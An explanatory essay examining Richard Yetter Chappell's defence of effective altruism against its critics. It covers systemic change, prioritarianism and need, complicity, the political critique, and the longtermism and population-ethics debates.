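# Richard Yetter Chappell's "Why Not Effective Altruism?" and the debate with effective altruism's critics

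## What does the paper defend?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. The name also refers to the movement of donors, researchers, charities and advisory organisations that pursues this project. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) defends the project against people who think it misguided or harmful. He concludes that no one can reasonably deny that trying to help others effectively is worthwhile, though there is plenty of room to disagree about how to do it.

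People in the movement work mainly in four areas, which Chappell describes as their current best guesses. One is global health and development, especially through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Another is animal welfare, mostly on factory farms, with growing attention to the suffering of wild animals. The third is global catastrophic risks, chiefly pandemics and AI. The fourth is building the EA community itself, to bring more resources to the other areas. On Chappell's account, new evidence could displace any of these, but effective altruism can't give up what he calls a "cause agnostic" commitment and others call cause neutrality. This means choosing which problem to work on based on evidence about where one can help most, regardless of what one cared about beforehand.

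### The backlash and the paper's history

The fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor convicted of fraud in November 2023, badly hurt the movement's reputation. Chappell is more interested in critics who would object to EA even without that scandal. Many of them appear in *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a 2023 essay collection edited by Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen. The contributors write mainly about animal advocacy, and many prefer grassroots activism and animal sanctuaries to the corporate campaigns and meat substitutes that EA funders support.

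Chappell (2023), in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, harshly criticised the book. He did praise one chapter, on how cage-free campaigns can backfire in India by leading urban shoppers to compare two kinds of factory-farmed egg and overlook the traditional farms where hens roam freely. His biggest complaint was that the rest of the book offered very little evidence or argument. He was also frustrated that he often couldn't tell whether an author thought EA was bad at promoting welfare or thought welfare was the wrong thing to promote. One contributor, Matthew Halteman, pointed out that the review had quoted as his own view a sentence that began "One might object". Chappell apologised and corrected the mistake, but it is relevant to his charge that EA's critics attack straw men.

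The review appeared on 2 May 2023. A week later, in *Why Not EA?*, Chappell (2023) posted a draft of the paper on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and asked for comments. He wanted a survey of common objections that a teacher could assign to undergraduates. The draft's abstract ended with the claim that "every decent person should share" EA's basic goals. A commenter called Jason advised him to tone this down, since a neutral reader would suspect that the paper either attacked straw men or defined EA's "core" so broadly that it was almost a truism. In the preprint of 16 November, the phrase was "all should share". Chappell made the change out of politeness, as he told another commenter that the old wording seemed to annoy people but was still his honest view.

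The forum user Pablo (2023) shared the preprint on 22 November in the post *Why not effective altruism?*, where Chappell pointed readers to a summary on his blog, *Good Thoughts*. *Public Affairs Quarterly* published the paper in 2024 in volume 38, issue 1, a special issue guest-edited by Theron Pummer of the University of St Andrews. Pummer told the journal's publisher, University of Illinois Press, that too many discussions of EA had become partisan, with people "cheering or booing rather than listening to each other". Pummer defends EA, but he looked for contributors with different perspectives, and one of the four contributors wrote against an argument in his book.

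Criticism of effective altruism (EA) has continued. After Bankman-Fried's sentencing in spring 2024, Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, counted two "mighty takedowns" of EA, one of them by the philosopher Leif Wenar in *Wired*. Griffith Review's *Uncanny virtue* (2026) is subtitled "The moral bankruptcy of effective altruism".

Chappell takes effective altruism's most criticized ideas and tries to separate a core claim in each from the disputable details. The longest part of the paper defends moral prioritization, the idea that we should generally try to achieve more good with the effort, time and money we give. He answers five worries about it: that nobody should tell people what to do with their own generosity, that prioritizing favours whatever is easy to measure, that local injustice should come first, that prioritizing means abandoning people who are expensive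 to help, and that some people find it inconvenient. He then defends earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. A cosmetic surgeon who gives away the extra income might do more good than a family doctor, and Chappell claims only that helping indirectly still counts, so long as the career is permissible. He also argues that while billionaires exist we should want them to give well, defends longtermism (the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time), and closes by addressing the objection that effective altruism's political effects are bad whatever its principles.

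### Utilitarianism with parts removed

Chappell calls the underlying philosophy beneficentrism, a label he set out in a blog post, *Beneficentrism* (2022). This is the view that promoting the general welfare matters deeply and should be among the central projects of a person's life. He also describes it as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Utilitarians think morality consists entirely of doing whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally, while a beneficentrist can think that promoting well-being is only one part of morality.

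A beneficentrist doesn't have to maximize the good in everything she does, or put all her money into promoting the general welfare. She can raise children or write novels for reasons unrelated to it. She can also accept deontic constraints, which are rules against harming some people even to help others more. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one patient for organs that would save five can still ask which charity saves the most lives per dollar.

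Chappell also leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part in the EA project. Pummer makes a bolder claim in the interview with his publisher. He says that just as you must, other things equal, save three drowning strangers over one, you must send your donation where it saves three distant strangers over one. *Effective altruism and requiring reasons to help others* (Sinclair 2024) examines the framework behind Pummer's view. According to Pummer, Sinclair objects that being able to help someone isn't enough by itself to create even a defeasible requirement to do so. Chappell doesn't need to take a side in this dispute, because he claims only that taking part in the EA project is good and morally better than not taking part.

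One act can be better than another without being obligatory. Suppose you are choosing between two generous acts, both beyond anything duty requires, and one will do more good. A thoughtful person has reason to pick that one, and picking the other is in a sense a practical mistake. But nobody has standing to tell you off for it, and you're still praiseworthy, just less so than you might have been. Chappell borrows here from scalar consequentialism, a theory that ranks acts as better or worse without drawing a line at which wrongdoing begins.

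Chappell doesn't rule out blame entirely, since some giving is so wasteful that criticism might be fair. A footnote makes a stronger case for blame than the main text does. Giving more costs the giver more, which is a natural excuse for not doing it, but sending the same money somewhere more effective usually costs nothing extra, so failing to do so looks gratuitous. This is close to Pummer's position, and a reader who finds the footnote convincing may wonder why the official claim is so mild. Chappell (2024) remains mild in *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, granting that a person could reasonably abstain from EA but denying that anyone could reasonably be hostile to it.

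Sebo (2024), in *Esoteric Altruism*, notes that treating EA as a practical project, not a theory of right and wrong, avoids the objection that utilitarianism demands too much, but may leave EA more exposed to the objection that utilitarianism is "esoteric", meaning it implies that nobody should accept it in practice. A theory could be true even if believing it did harm, but a project for doing good would fail if it did harm whenever people took it up.

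### Comparing a gamble with a sure thing

Cause neutrality requires a way to compare very different efforts. The usual measure is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual*, Chappell (2023) compares a 10% chance of saving a million lives with the certainty of saving 1,000. The gamble has an expected value of 100,000 lives, a hundred times that of the certain option, but a 90% chance of saving nobody. Someone with a cause-neutral concern for the general good has to be open to the idea that the gamble is better, and that shrimp welfare might matter more than saving a human life.

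Chappell allows people to give extra weight to the worst-off or to be modestly averse to risk, and he doesn't insist that they strictly maximize expected value. He also accepts many kinds of evidence. Randomized controlled trials, which assign a programme to some people by lot and compare them with the rest, are valuable where researchers can run them. But Chappell says any good reason for belief can count, including the historical record of a political movement. He points out that if we could act only on trials, we could justify doing very little.

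### Principles without the movement

Alice Crary, one of the editors of the 2023 volume, has a different target. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, she sets aside whether a person could be an effective altruist without being a consequentialist (someone who judges acts wholly by their consequences) and focuses on the consequentialist outlook that has in fact shaped EA's institutions. Crary (2024), in *Debate about Effective Altruism*, adds that effective altruists don't use "reason" and "evidence" in the ordinary sense, but as part of a highly technical programme that relies on randomized trials or something similar, together with the metrics of welfare economics.

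Chappell asks whether some version of EA is worth pursuing, rather than defending the movement as it exists. He thinks a person deciding how to live needs an answer to that question, not to whether she should defer to actual effective altruists (of course she shouldn't, in his view). Whether critics describe the movement accurately is, he says, a sociological question of limited philosophical interest. He also suspects that the critics object to something deeper than how the movement applies its principles, because otherwise they would say that EA is a great idea and explain how to do it better. He wants to know whether that deeper objection is reasonable. He admits that he has a practical motive too, since he knows how to argue about ethical principles but not with someone who thinks abolishing capitalism is the best bet for improving the world.

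This is a fair way to choose a topic, but it limits what the paper can show. A reader could accept everything it says about the principles and still think the organisations do more harm than good, or still share Crary's complaint about what those organisations count as evidence. Chappell gives a permissive account of what evidence an effective altruist may consider, but that doesn't show what grantmakers do consider. He does point to their funding of speculative work on existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential) as a sign that they don't wait for trials.

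### Is it just a truism?

If the principles are so hard to deny, there may be little to defend. The writer Freddie deBoer makes this objection in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. He argues that nobody could disagree with a standard definition of EA because it has about as much content as a philosophy as "do politics good" has as a platform. When he looks for content in the specifics, he finds debates about termite sentience, a proposal to drive predators extinct for the sake of their prey, and a fixation on apocalyptic AI. He calls EA a shell game because he thinks its good ideas are shared by everybody and only its bad ones are distinctive.

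A forum user called lastmistborn made a milder version of this complaint under Pablo's post, saying that Chappell had watered EA down until it was hard to tell from any other philanthropy. The user suspected that insiders understood EA differently from people who knew it through its published materials, because its ideas had changed so fast over seven or eight years. The user also wanted to see how far those ideas could be stretched before EA stopped being EA.

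Chappell writes in the paper that he would call the principles truisms if people didn't neglect them so widely, and his December 2023 reply to deBoer rests entirely on that neglect. He argues that few donors seriously try to do the most good they can with a donation, and that the same is true of activists and people in "ethical" careers. Donors give to the local children's hospital or the puppy shelter and never look into tropical diseases. DeBoer himself dismisses shrimp welfare and existential risk without argument, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere interest in the general good wherever it may lie.

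The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*. He defines effective altruism as giving a fixed share of your income, traditionally 10%, or working for a charity, after thinking about where help does the most good as hard as hedge fund managers think about stocks. He guesses that under a tenth of people meet the giving condition and under a tenth of those do the thinking, which comes to fewer than one person in a hundred. His guesses fit the shortage of rival beneficentrist movements, which Chappell (2022) had pointed to in *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* by asking what one would look like. If everyone who gives to charity already shared the project, there ought to be several.

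Alexander also compares EA to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many drinkers want to quit and a few join a group that helps them do it. He says he probably wouldn't give much without the public pledge he took years ago, and Chappell credits the same pledge with moving him to do far more good. This is a decent answer to deBoer, but it is about the movement. Once the defence of a truism depends on how few people act on it, the groups that get people to act become part of the case, and their conduct is harder to treat as a side issue.

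So deBoer is wrong that "literally everyone" who tries to be charitable is already doing this. But his dilemma is harder to answer than that slogan, because the reply makes the principle more demanding. "Do more good rather than less, other things equal" is nearly undeniable and also fairly banal. Impartial concern for any creature's welfare, including at long odds, is rare, and a person can reject it without being confused. Chappell more or less concedes this when he says that someone who only wants to make a near-certain difference to human lives has a fine goal, and that he merely thinks a broader one is better. He may be right, but the paper's confident claim that nobody can reasonably dispute the core fits the banal principle much better than the demanding one.

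Other critics have accused Chappell, or EA generally, of a motte-and-bailey, in which a person advances a bold claim, retreats to a safe one under pressure, and returns to the bold claim when the critic has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this trick after a kind of medieval castle, where the lord wants to occupy the pleasant land (the bailey) but can more easily defend the tower (the motte). Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularise the term. According to these critics, the safe claim is beneficentrism and the bold one is a total impartiality that leaves no room for family or country.

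Chappell later replied that the critics have it backwards. He called their own move a "schmotte-and-bailey" because they treat the view he has long argued for as a refuge (the motte), then invent a more extreme one (the bailey) for him to hold. He offers two tests, which are whether the proponent would be satisfied if you joined them in the motte, and whether they need the bailey to support what they recommend. On the first, Chappell says he would be delighted if more people accepted beneficentrism and acted on it. On the second, preferring an effective charity to a less effective one doesn't stop anybody from looking after their children or doing jury duty.

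Chappell's reply to the charge of secret utilitarianism seems right. But he can pass the satisfaction test only for himself, and other effective altruists may want much more than he does. The answer to his other question depends on the recommendation. Buying malaria nets requires only beneficentrism, but putting the prevention of human extinction ahead of malaria usually requires further premises, often about the value of people who don't yet exist. Chappell argues for those premises separately and says that a reader could reject them and keep the core.

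## Does effective altruism neglect justice and systemic change?

Critics on the left often complain that effective altruists treat the symptoms of poverty and leave its causes alone, an objection philosophers call the institutional critique. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary argues that EA's methods are best at detecting the short-term effects of single actions, so they undervalue coordinated efforts to change the structures that keep producing misery. Critics call this measurability bias. Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-aligned group that rates animal charities. Of the eight farmed-animal organisations it recommended in 2019, six worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. The group explained that it was more confident in its assessments of such reforms than in those of attempts to change the system. Crary fears that the reforms could strengthen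 the industry.

The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a similar complaint in 2015, in a review of *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. In the passage reproduced in e-flux's *Stop the robot apocalypse*, she notes that the word "oppression" appears once in the book. She also says MacAskill uses "the proprietary language of the illness" he wants to treat, meaning the language of global capitalism, with its emphasis on efficiency and quantification. She admits that halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to one of the charities it endorses.

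### Chappell's dilemma

Chappell replies with a dilemma for any critic who says EA can't recognise the need for systemic change. If the critic's total evidence supports the view that working for such change is better in expectation than safer alternatives, EA's principles recommend it. If it doesn't, then on her own view she has no basis for preferring systemic change. He argues similarly that if favouring what is easy to measure does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for this measurability bias.

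Chappell takes $5,000 as the cost of saving a child's life through GiveWell's top charities, so $1 million saves 200 lives. Suppose the same million could instead fund a political campaign that would save 10,000 lives if it succeeded. The campaign breaks even at a 2% chance of success, since 2% of 10,000 is 200. An effective altruist should fund the campaign if its chance of success is 5%, because it would then save 500 lives in expectation, but should buy malaria nets if the chance is only 1%.

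The $5,000 figure is still about right. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, lists average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At these costs, the break-even chance ranges from 1.8% to 2.9%.

The 2% has to be the amount by which the million dollars raises the chance of success, though. A campaign with a 60% chance of winning may have the same chance without your money, in which case your donation saves nobody. This is easy to forget when arguing from history. Schliesser points out that South Korea went from very poor to rich within a generation, and he is fairly confident that foreign charity wasn't among the important causes. He asks whether promoting better institutions, free trade and free movement might do more over time than direct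 giving. South Korea's growth shows how much there is to gain, but a donor can't infer from it how much a million dollars would improve another country's odds.

### When nobody can name the odds

An obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the campaign's chance is 5% or 1%. Srinivasan asks in her review, "What's the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary?" She thinks answering would require assigning a value and a probability to a world so different that we might not recognise ourselves in it. In a comment on Chappell's draft, a forum user called Moya compared our situation to standing on a hill and knowing that higher hills exist but not how to reach them, so any particular step might take us down. Moya accepted that supporters of systemic change often can't do the calculations, but denied that this leaves them with no basis for trying.

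Chappell answered that the words "in expectation" already cover uncertainty. Nobody has to write out a calculation, and historical evidence counts too. But a would-be revolutionary does need at least a rough idea of what a revolution would bring. If she has none, Chappell sees little reason to attempt one. He thinks it especially indefensible to pass up saving a life for a gamble she doesn't believe is clearly positive.

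That seems right, but a rough estimate can be too wide to show which option is better. Suppose that all the relevant history and political science supports only the estimate that the million would raise the campaign's chances by between 0.1% and 10%. The expected number of lives saved then runs from 10 to 1,000, and the 200 from malaria nets falls inside that range, so nobody can claim that either option is better. The dilemma therefore defeats a critic who says that EA is plainly wrong to prefer nets, but it doesn't support that preference. A donor who chooses nets because their effects are easier to count is doing what the critics complain about. She could defend this as caution, but she would then be basing her choice on caution rather than on the evidence.

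Crary goes further than Moya. She grants that effective altruists are partly right to reply that they can count collective efforts too. Her deeper objection is that attempts to reorganise society belong to "the unpredictable realm of politics", and that evaluating them by EA's methods is "manifestly confused". She draws on Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and other mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers. As she presents their view, people recognise what matters in a situation through a developed sensitivity to it, never from a neutral standpoint. Acting rightly sometimes means promoting welfare and sometimes means something else, such as giving people what they're owed. Crary denies that someone who acts justly when the situation calls for it has brought about a morally worse result, even if acting differently would have done more for people's welfare.

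This escapes the dilemma, because someone who rejects any common scale of better and worse bets can refuse both options. But Crary herself judges which efforts are more likely to work. She advises people who want to shut down factory farms to drop EA for efforts that take account of the political and economic forces behind the farms, because only those "have a shot at being more than accidentally effective". If that judgement is sound, an effective altruist can use it.

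### Acting alone and acting together

Srinivasan also called EA "profoundly individualistic", because it focuses on what one person should do and takes the rest of the world as given. McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), thought this was the right approach. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote, and he can decide only what he will do, though that can include trying to reform his state. He compared the critics to people who condemn a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working on its root causes.

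In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2018), Dietz tried to give the charge of individualism a better foundation. Broi explains the argument with a game in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019). Two effective altruists, Alice and Bob, each choose between A and B. If both choose A, the outcome is worth 2. If both choose B, it's worth 1, and if they choose differently, it's worth nothing. Suppose each expects the other to choose B, and so chooses B too. Each has then done the most good they could given the other's choice, but together they have produced 1 when they could have produced 2. Dietz concludes that EA neglects collective obligations. His tentative example is Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which might have won if the whole EA movement had funded it.

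Broi doubts that donors ever face this game. One more donor to an already well-funded campaign slightly raises its chance of winning, and many donors raise it roughly in proportion to their number, so their effect doesn't jump suddenly from nothing to victory. People can also talk to each other, and if a joint project is good enough, Alice's action with the highest expected value may be to contact Bob. If she has no reason to think he will cooperate, believing in a collective obligation won't get them to the better outcome.

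Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that EA is a social movement, and that other theories can explain why its members should be ready to cooperate and pool their money, so effective altruists don't have to accept that groups as such have obligations. He also thinks Dietz has misread the other critics, who want to change EA's recommendations to individuals.

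Broi thinks critics should look instead at a working assumption in EA research, that each extra dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before. For some political causes, each extra dollar may do more good. Suppose a campaign needs $10 million to have an even chance of saving 10,000 people, and any smaller sum achieves nothing. A donor with $1 million who considers only what her own money adds will buy bed nets and save 200 people. Ten such donors will save 2,000 people, but they could have expected to save 5,000 by funding the campaign together.

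Chappell sees this as a factual disagreement about particular causes, not a bias. He expects that, given compelling evidence, large EA grantmakers would fund such a campaign and people on the EA Forum would organise the smaller donors. He may well be right, since donors who want to do the most good have good reason to coordinate. But somebody has to look for causes like this before there can be compelling evidence about them, and researchers who assume that returns always diminish won't look for them.

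### Justice and need

Other critics think that welfare is the wrong thing to compare. In an essay that Chappell quotes, Crary, Gruen and Adams say that EA's metrics can't capture "historically sedimented structural injustices". Chappell objects that they never explain why, given that effective altruists are willing to make rough estimates of even the value of humanity's future. If their worry is that no credible estimate would put fighting these injustices ahead of saving people from malaria, he thinks they are objecting to cause neutrality itself.

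An American might accept that and still think she should protect her compatriots from racism before she protects Nigerians from malaria. Chappell offers a compromise in which she meets her special obligations first, as parents do with their children, and then helps others as effectively as she can. He isn't convinced that local justice has this priority, and he suggests it would be indecent, even unjust, to neglect the greater plight of the global poor. The compromise also works only if she has money left after meeting her duties of justice.

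Another objection concerns fairness among strangers. In 2016 Mark Goldring, then the head of Oxfam GB, told the magazine *Third Sector* that applying EA to all of Oxfam's programmes could exclude the people who most need help. Schooling costs more per child in South Sudan than in Bangladesh, but he thought that working only where it's cheaper would abandon the South Sudanese children. Chappell replies that individuals matter, not the groups they belong to. He supposes that the same money could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling, so by Goldring's own standard it would abandon more children.

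In a comment on Chappell's draft, Paul Currion, who describes himself as a sharp critic of the humanitarian sector, objected that Oxfam decides where to work based on need rather than cost. He argued that children in South Sudan may need help more because they face higher barriers, and that an argument for passing over 100 children looks very different when it is used to justify leaving an entire country. Another commenter, David Mathers, suggested that Goldring could be a prioritarian, someone who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

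Priority to the worse off can justify helping fewer people, but only if the priority is large enough. Helping 100 South Sudanese children is better than helping 1,000 Bangladeshi children only if each South Sudanese child counts more than ten times as much. Currion's own case is less extreme: the money could educate 1,000 boys or 800 girls who face more barriers. A girl then has to count just over 1.25 times as much as a boy, which many people would accept. Ten times is much harder to defend when all the children lack a school. Schooling might do more for each child in South Sudan, which would lower the priority needed, but an effective altruist would count that extra benefit anyway.

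Need doesn't explain why Oxfam should work in both countries, either. As Chappell told Mathers, a charity that gave priority to the worst-off would spend all its money in South Sudan and abandon the Bangladeshis. Splitting the money makes sense if returns fall as a programme grows, for example because a small core of educated citizens does the most for a country's development. It could also make sense if everyone has a claim to a fair chance of help. Chappell isn't persuaded, since luck already decides who is in the group that's cheaper to help, but he thinks critics could usefully develop the idea. Cost-effectiveness needn't mean leaving either country. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists both among the 32 countries where it funded programmes.

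### Complicity and where the money comes from

In the introduction to their 2023 collection, Adams, Crary and Gruen say that effective altruists "support some of the very social structures that cause suffering", and thereby undermine their own efforts to do the most good. Chappell calls this "terrible reasoning", because even the best structures, such as democracy, cause some suffering, and a bad one may be too costly or risky to replace. A forum user called pseudonym thought the editors were making a factual claim that EA is counterproductive in practice, and that Chappell had misread it as a claim that complicity is always wrong. Chappell replied by pointing to the word "thereby". In his view, the editors treat complicity as enough by itself to undermine those efforts, and never try to show that it does more harm than good.

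Chappell is right that a programme can support a harmful structure without doing net harm. If it saves 200 lives but causes 50 deaths by strengthening a regime, it still saves 150 on balance. But the editors don't need to show net harm, as he asks them to. To show that EA fails to do the *most* good, they only have to find an alternative that would have saved more than 150 lives. Chappell says they don't attempt that comparison.

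Some economists have tried to trace the harm. McMahan is scathing about EA's philosophical critics but finds writers such as Angus Deaton "quite forceful". They argue that charities can undercut states and keep discontent low enough for dictators to stay in power. Aid can also free up local revenue for weapons and soldiers. Researchers can investigate these claims country by country, and the answers could change which charities a donor should support.

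Critics also object to earning to give. Chappell defends it only for permissible careers, but Moya objected that permissibility comes in degrees and can change during a career. Chappell agreed that a donor has to weigh lesser harms too. Donating an extra $50,000 a year saves about ten lives at $5,000 each, so a banker whose work causes more deaths than that should find another job. Schliesser worries that some of these careers leave the world's poorest worse off overall. Srinivasan thinks you shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because what you do with your own life matters morally. Someone who agrees with her can still give effectively from another job.

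Chappell sees no conflict between wanting billionaires to give well and trying to make the system more equal. Coefficient Giving, the large EA funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, believes that its support for GiveWell's recommendations has saved over 100,000 lives. When a commenter suggested that powerful people might do harm by trying to do good, Chappell replied that under EA's principles we should then warn them and steer them towards something better. He allows that the better option could even be paying extra tax, though he would find that surprising.

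This answers the worry about harm, but in her *Open to Debate* remarks, Crary (2024) also calls EA anti-democratic because it shapes policy with little accountability. A billionaire could do a lot of good and still have more say over other people's lives than anyone should.

### The political critique

In her foreword to the 2023 volume, Srinivasan says that political critique should look past movements' descriptions of themselves to their effects, including "which people they empower and which they silence". Critics who take this approach often accuse EA of giving "moral cover" to the wealthy.

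Chappell gives two reasons for distrusting such arguments. First, he thinks we should have a strong presumption in favour of truth and transparency, so people need a strong justification for discouraging others from accepting true moral principles because of the effects of accepting them. Second, he thinks political judgements are especially prone to bias, and he finds it suspicious that the people who want to suppress EA's principles for the greater good are never utilitarians. Several contributors to the book complain that EA-minded funders no longer support their work, and in his review Chappell compared it to Frédéric Bastiat's satirical petition, in which candlemakers ask for protection from the sun.

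The argument from truth doesn't apply to many of the critics it is aimed at. The forum user yefreitor pointed out that political critics are usually talking about the movement that exists. Chappell replied that Srinivasan and Crary also attack its "utilitarian" foundations. But this reply weakens the charge of dishonesty, because Crary thinks the principles are false, and arguing against them for that reason isn't asking anyone to lie.

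Chappell then turns the charge of "moral cover" against the critics. He argues that by denouncing EA, they give cover to comfortable people who would rather not donate more, rethink their careers or admire a generous billionaire. He concludes that EA's political opponents have "very likely caused the deaths of a great many children". He explains in a footnote that he means the deaths wouldn't have happened if the critics had acted differently, though the critics aren't the direct cause.

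To support this claim, Chappell would need to estimate how much money the critics stopped people from giving, where it would have gone, and whether other donors replaced it. He would also have to subtract any lives saved because criticism led to better giving. He gives the cost of saving a life and notes that Open Philanthropy alone gave $350 million through GiveWell in 2022. He also imagines a critic talking one person out of donating $50,000 a year, which would lead to about ten more deaths annually. But he identifies no actual donor who gave less, and he doesn't estimate the total. Brennan.W, another forum user, told Chappell that he had made a very large claim without evidence and treated all of EA's political opponents as one group.

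The claim is plausible. A loss of $5 million in donations, less than 1% of the $616 million that GiveWell (2026) raised in its 2025 metrics year, would mean about 1,000 deaths. But such a small loss would be very hard to detect. GiveWell's fundraising rose 49% that year, and it might or might not have risen further without the critics. Surveys of people who considered a giving pledge and decided against it would be more useful than fundraising totals, as would an experiment that showed critical essays to a random half of potential donors and compared what the two halves gave.

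Without anything like that, "very likely" is too strong. Chappell also makes the mistake he finds in the complicity argument, because he points to one way critics could do harm without weighing it against any good they do.

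## Does the defence of longtermism succeed?

Unlike the children protected by malaria nets, most of the people longtermists want to help don't exist yet, and never will if humanity dies out first. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya writes that if our species lasts another million years, which is typical for a mammal, at a tenth of today's population, there will be 8 trillion more people, compared with about 8 billion alive now. Setiya was reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the 2022 book from which Chappell takes his definition of longtermism. Setiya thinks the book's conclusions depend on contentious claims in population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off they should be.

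Chappell first addresses an easier complaint, that it's odd to think about future millennia while people are suffering today. He expects his readers to agree that a child dying of malaria overseas matters as much as one nearby, and he thinks distance in time matters no more intrinsically than distance in space. This is hard to dispute. If badly stored waste poisons a village in 300 years, the villagers will be just as ill as if it happened tomorrow. But if humanity went extinct, there would be no future people to harm, and Chappell accepts that enabling people to exist is different from improving their lives.

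Chappell next addresses readers who accept the asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. He argues that even they should fear "S-risks", the risks of astronomical suffering in the future, so they can be longtermists in a broad sense. They might not mind extinction, though. In a footnote, Chappell says the asymmetry seems to make voluntary extinction the best possible outcome, since it would prevent all future misery and the loss of happy lives wouldn't count. He finds this absurd. To explain why extinction would be a terrible loss to the future, he needs the life-affirming view that it's better, all else equal, if more good lives exist.

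### How much should a new life count?

Total utilitarians think that creating a happy life is as good as adding the same amount of happiness to an existing life. Chappell defends a more moderate view, on which we have strong reasons to care about particular people who already exist, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring more good lives into the world. So it's more important to save a child than to help a couple conceive one, though both are good.

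Weak reasons can add up. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction, and each counts for 1% as much as a person alive today. Together they count for as much as 10 billion living people, more than everyone alive. If each counted for less than about 0.8%, the living would count for more. With Setiya's 8 trillion future people, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

But extinction would kill the living too, so nobody has to choose between the living and the unborn in this way. Setiya describes a more useful choice, between saving a million lives today and reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million. The reduction saves 8 million future lives in expectation, so a total utilitarian prefers it. If future lives get 1% of the weight of present ones, those 8 million count for only 80,000. The reduction also saves 8,000 living people in expectation, which brings the total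 to 88,000, far short of a million. The reduction is better only if the weight is above about 12%.

Chappell doesn't specify a weight in the paper. Elsewhere he has said he'd be most comfortable with around a half, though he could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A weight of a half is enough to favour preventing extinction in Setiya's case. It also means that, all else being equal, creating three happy people does more good than saving one child's life. Someone who can't accept this will want a lower weight, which makes the case for preventing extinction depend much more on how large the future will be and how much people can reduce the risk.

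The arithmetic also assumes that many weak claims can outweigh a few strong ones. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about this. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could matter as much as one death. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million gives each future person only a one-in-a-million better chance of a life, which looks like a very weak claim next to the claim of someone dying now. These doubts also raise a problem for ordinary policies such as building crash barriers, which give each driver only a tiny benefit. But Chappell says only that weaker reasons "may add up", and someone who shares Curran's doubts needs an argument that they do.

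### The repugnant conclusion

Critics often cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" as a reason to reject the idea that extra lives are good. Imagine world A, where 10 billion people have wonderful lives with 100 units of well-being each, and world Z, where 2 trillion people have lives barely worth living, with 1 unit each. A contains 1 trillion units and Z contains 2 trillion, so a total utilitarian must prefer Z.

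Chappell replies that the same problem arises within a single life. Suppose a year in utopia is worth 100 units and a drab year is worth 1. A century in utopia is then worth 10,000 units, but 20,000 drab years are worth twice that. Most people would still choose the century. They can't defend that choice by saying that extra good time has no value, because then an early death would be harmless. If they find some other way to keep quantity from outweighing quality, Chappell thinks they can use it for populations too. If there's no such way, everyone has to accept a repugnant conclusion.

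In *Puzzles for Everyone*, a direct reply to Setiya, Chappell adds that neutrality about future lives doesn't even imply that A is better than Z, only that neither is better.

A defender of neutrality can still resist the comparison with a single life, because a woman who dies at 30 loses the years she would have had, while someone who is never conceived loses nothing. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has tried to derive the repugnant conclusion from what is good for individuals. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, writes that Nebel's most controversial premise is that an additional chance of existing can be better for a person. Defenders of neutrality have good reason to deny this premise.

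The theories Chappell suggests could also weaken his appeal to the vast number of future lives. He wants a theory that ranks utopia above both world Z and a lifeless planet, and he suspects that only two kinds could do so: perfectionism, which gives special value to excellence, and variable value views, on which each extra life adds less as the population grows. But on a variable value view, a trillion extra lives may be worth far less than a trillion times the first. In the paper, Chappell says that life-affirming longtermism has theoretical benefits "without corresponding costs". He is more candid in *Puzzles for Everyone*, where he says that all the options have severe drawbacks and that he's far from confident of a solution.

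### Utopia and the lifeless rock

Chappell thinks neutrality has far worse implications than world Z. It implies that utopia is no better a prospect than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for people now alive could make up for no one existing after them. He suggests that readers tempted by the party imagine Cleopatra had made the same choice.

Before answering this, neutralists have to show that their view is consistent. Suppose that having a child with a good life is exactly as good as having no child, and that having the same child with an even better life is also as good as having no child. It follows that the two lives are equally good, which is plainly false. Setiya replies that neutral options are "on a par", not equal. Being a philosopher may be on a par with being a poet, and a pay rise for the philosopher needn't change that, although it's better to be a well-paid philosopher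 than a badly paid one.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, instead restricts neutrality to cases where no other available outcome is better for the people added. So the child's merely good life is not a neutral addition if the parents could have given the child a better one. This removes the contradiction, but it still implies that a utopia in which everyone has the best life available to them is exactly as good as the empty rock.

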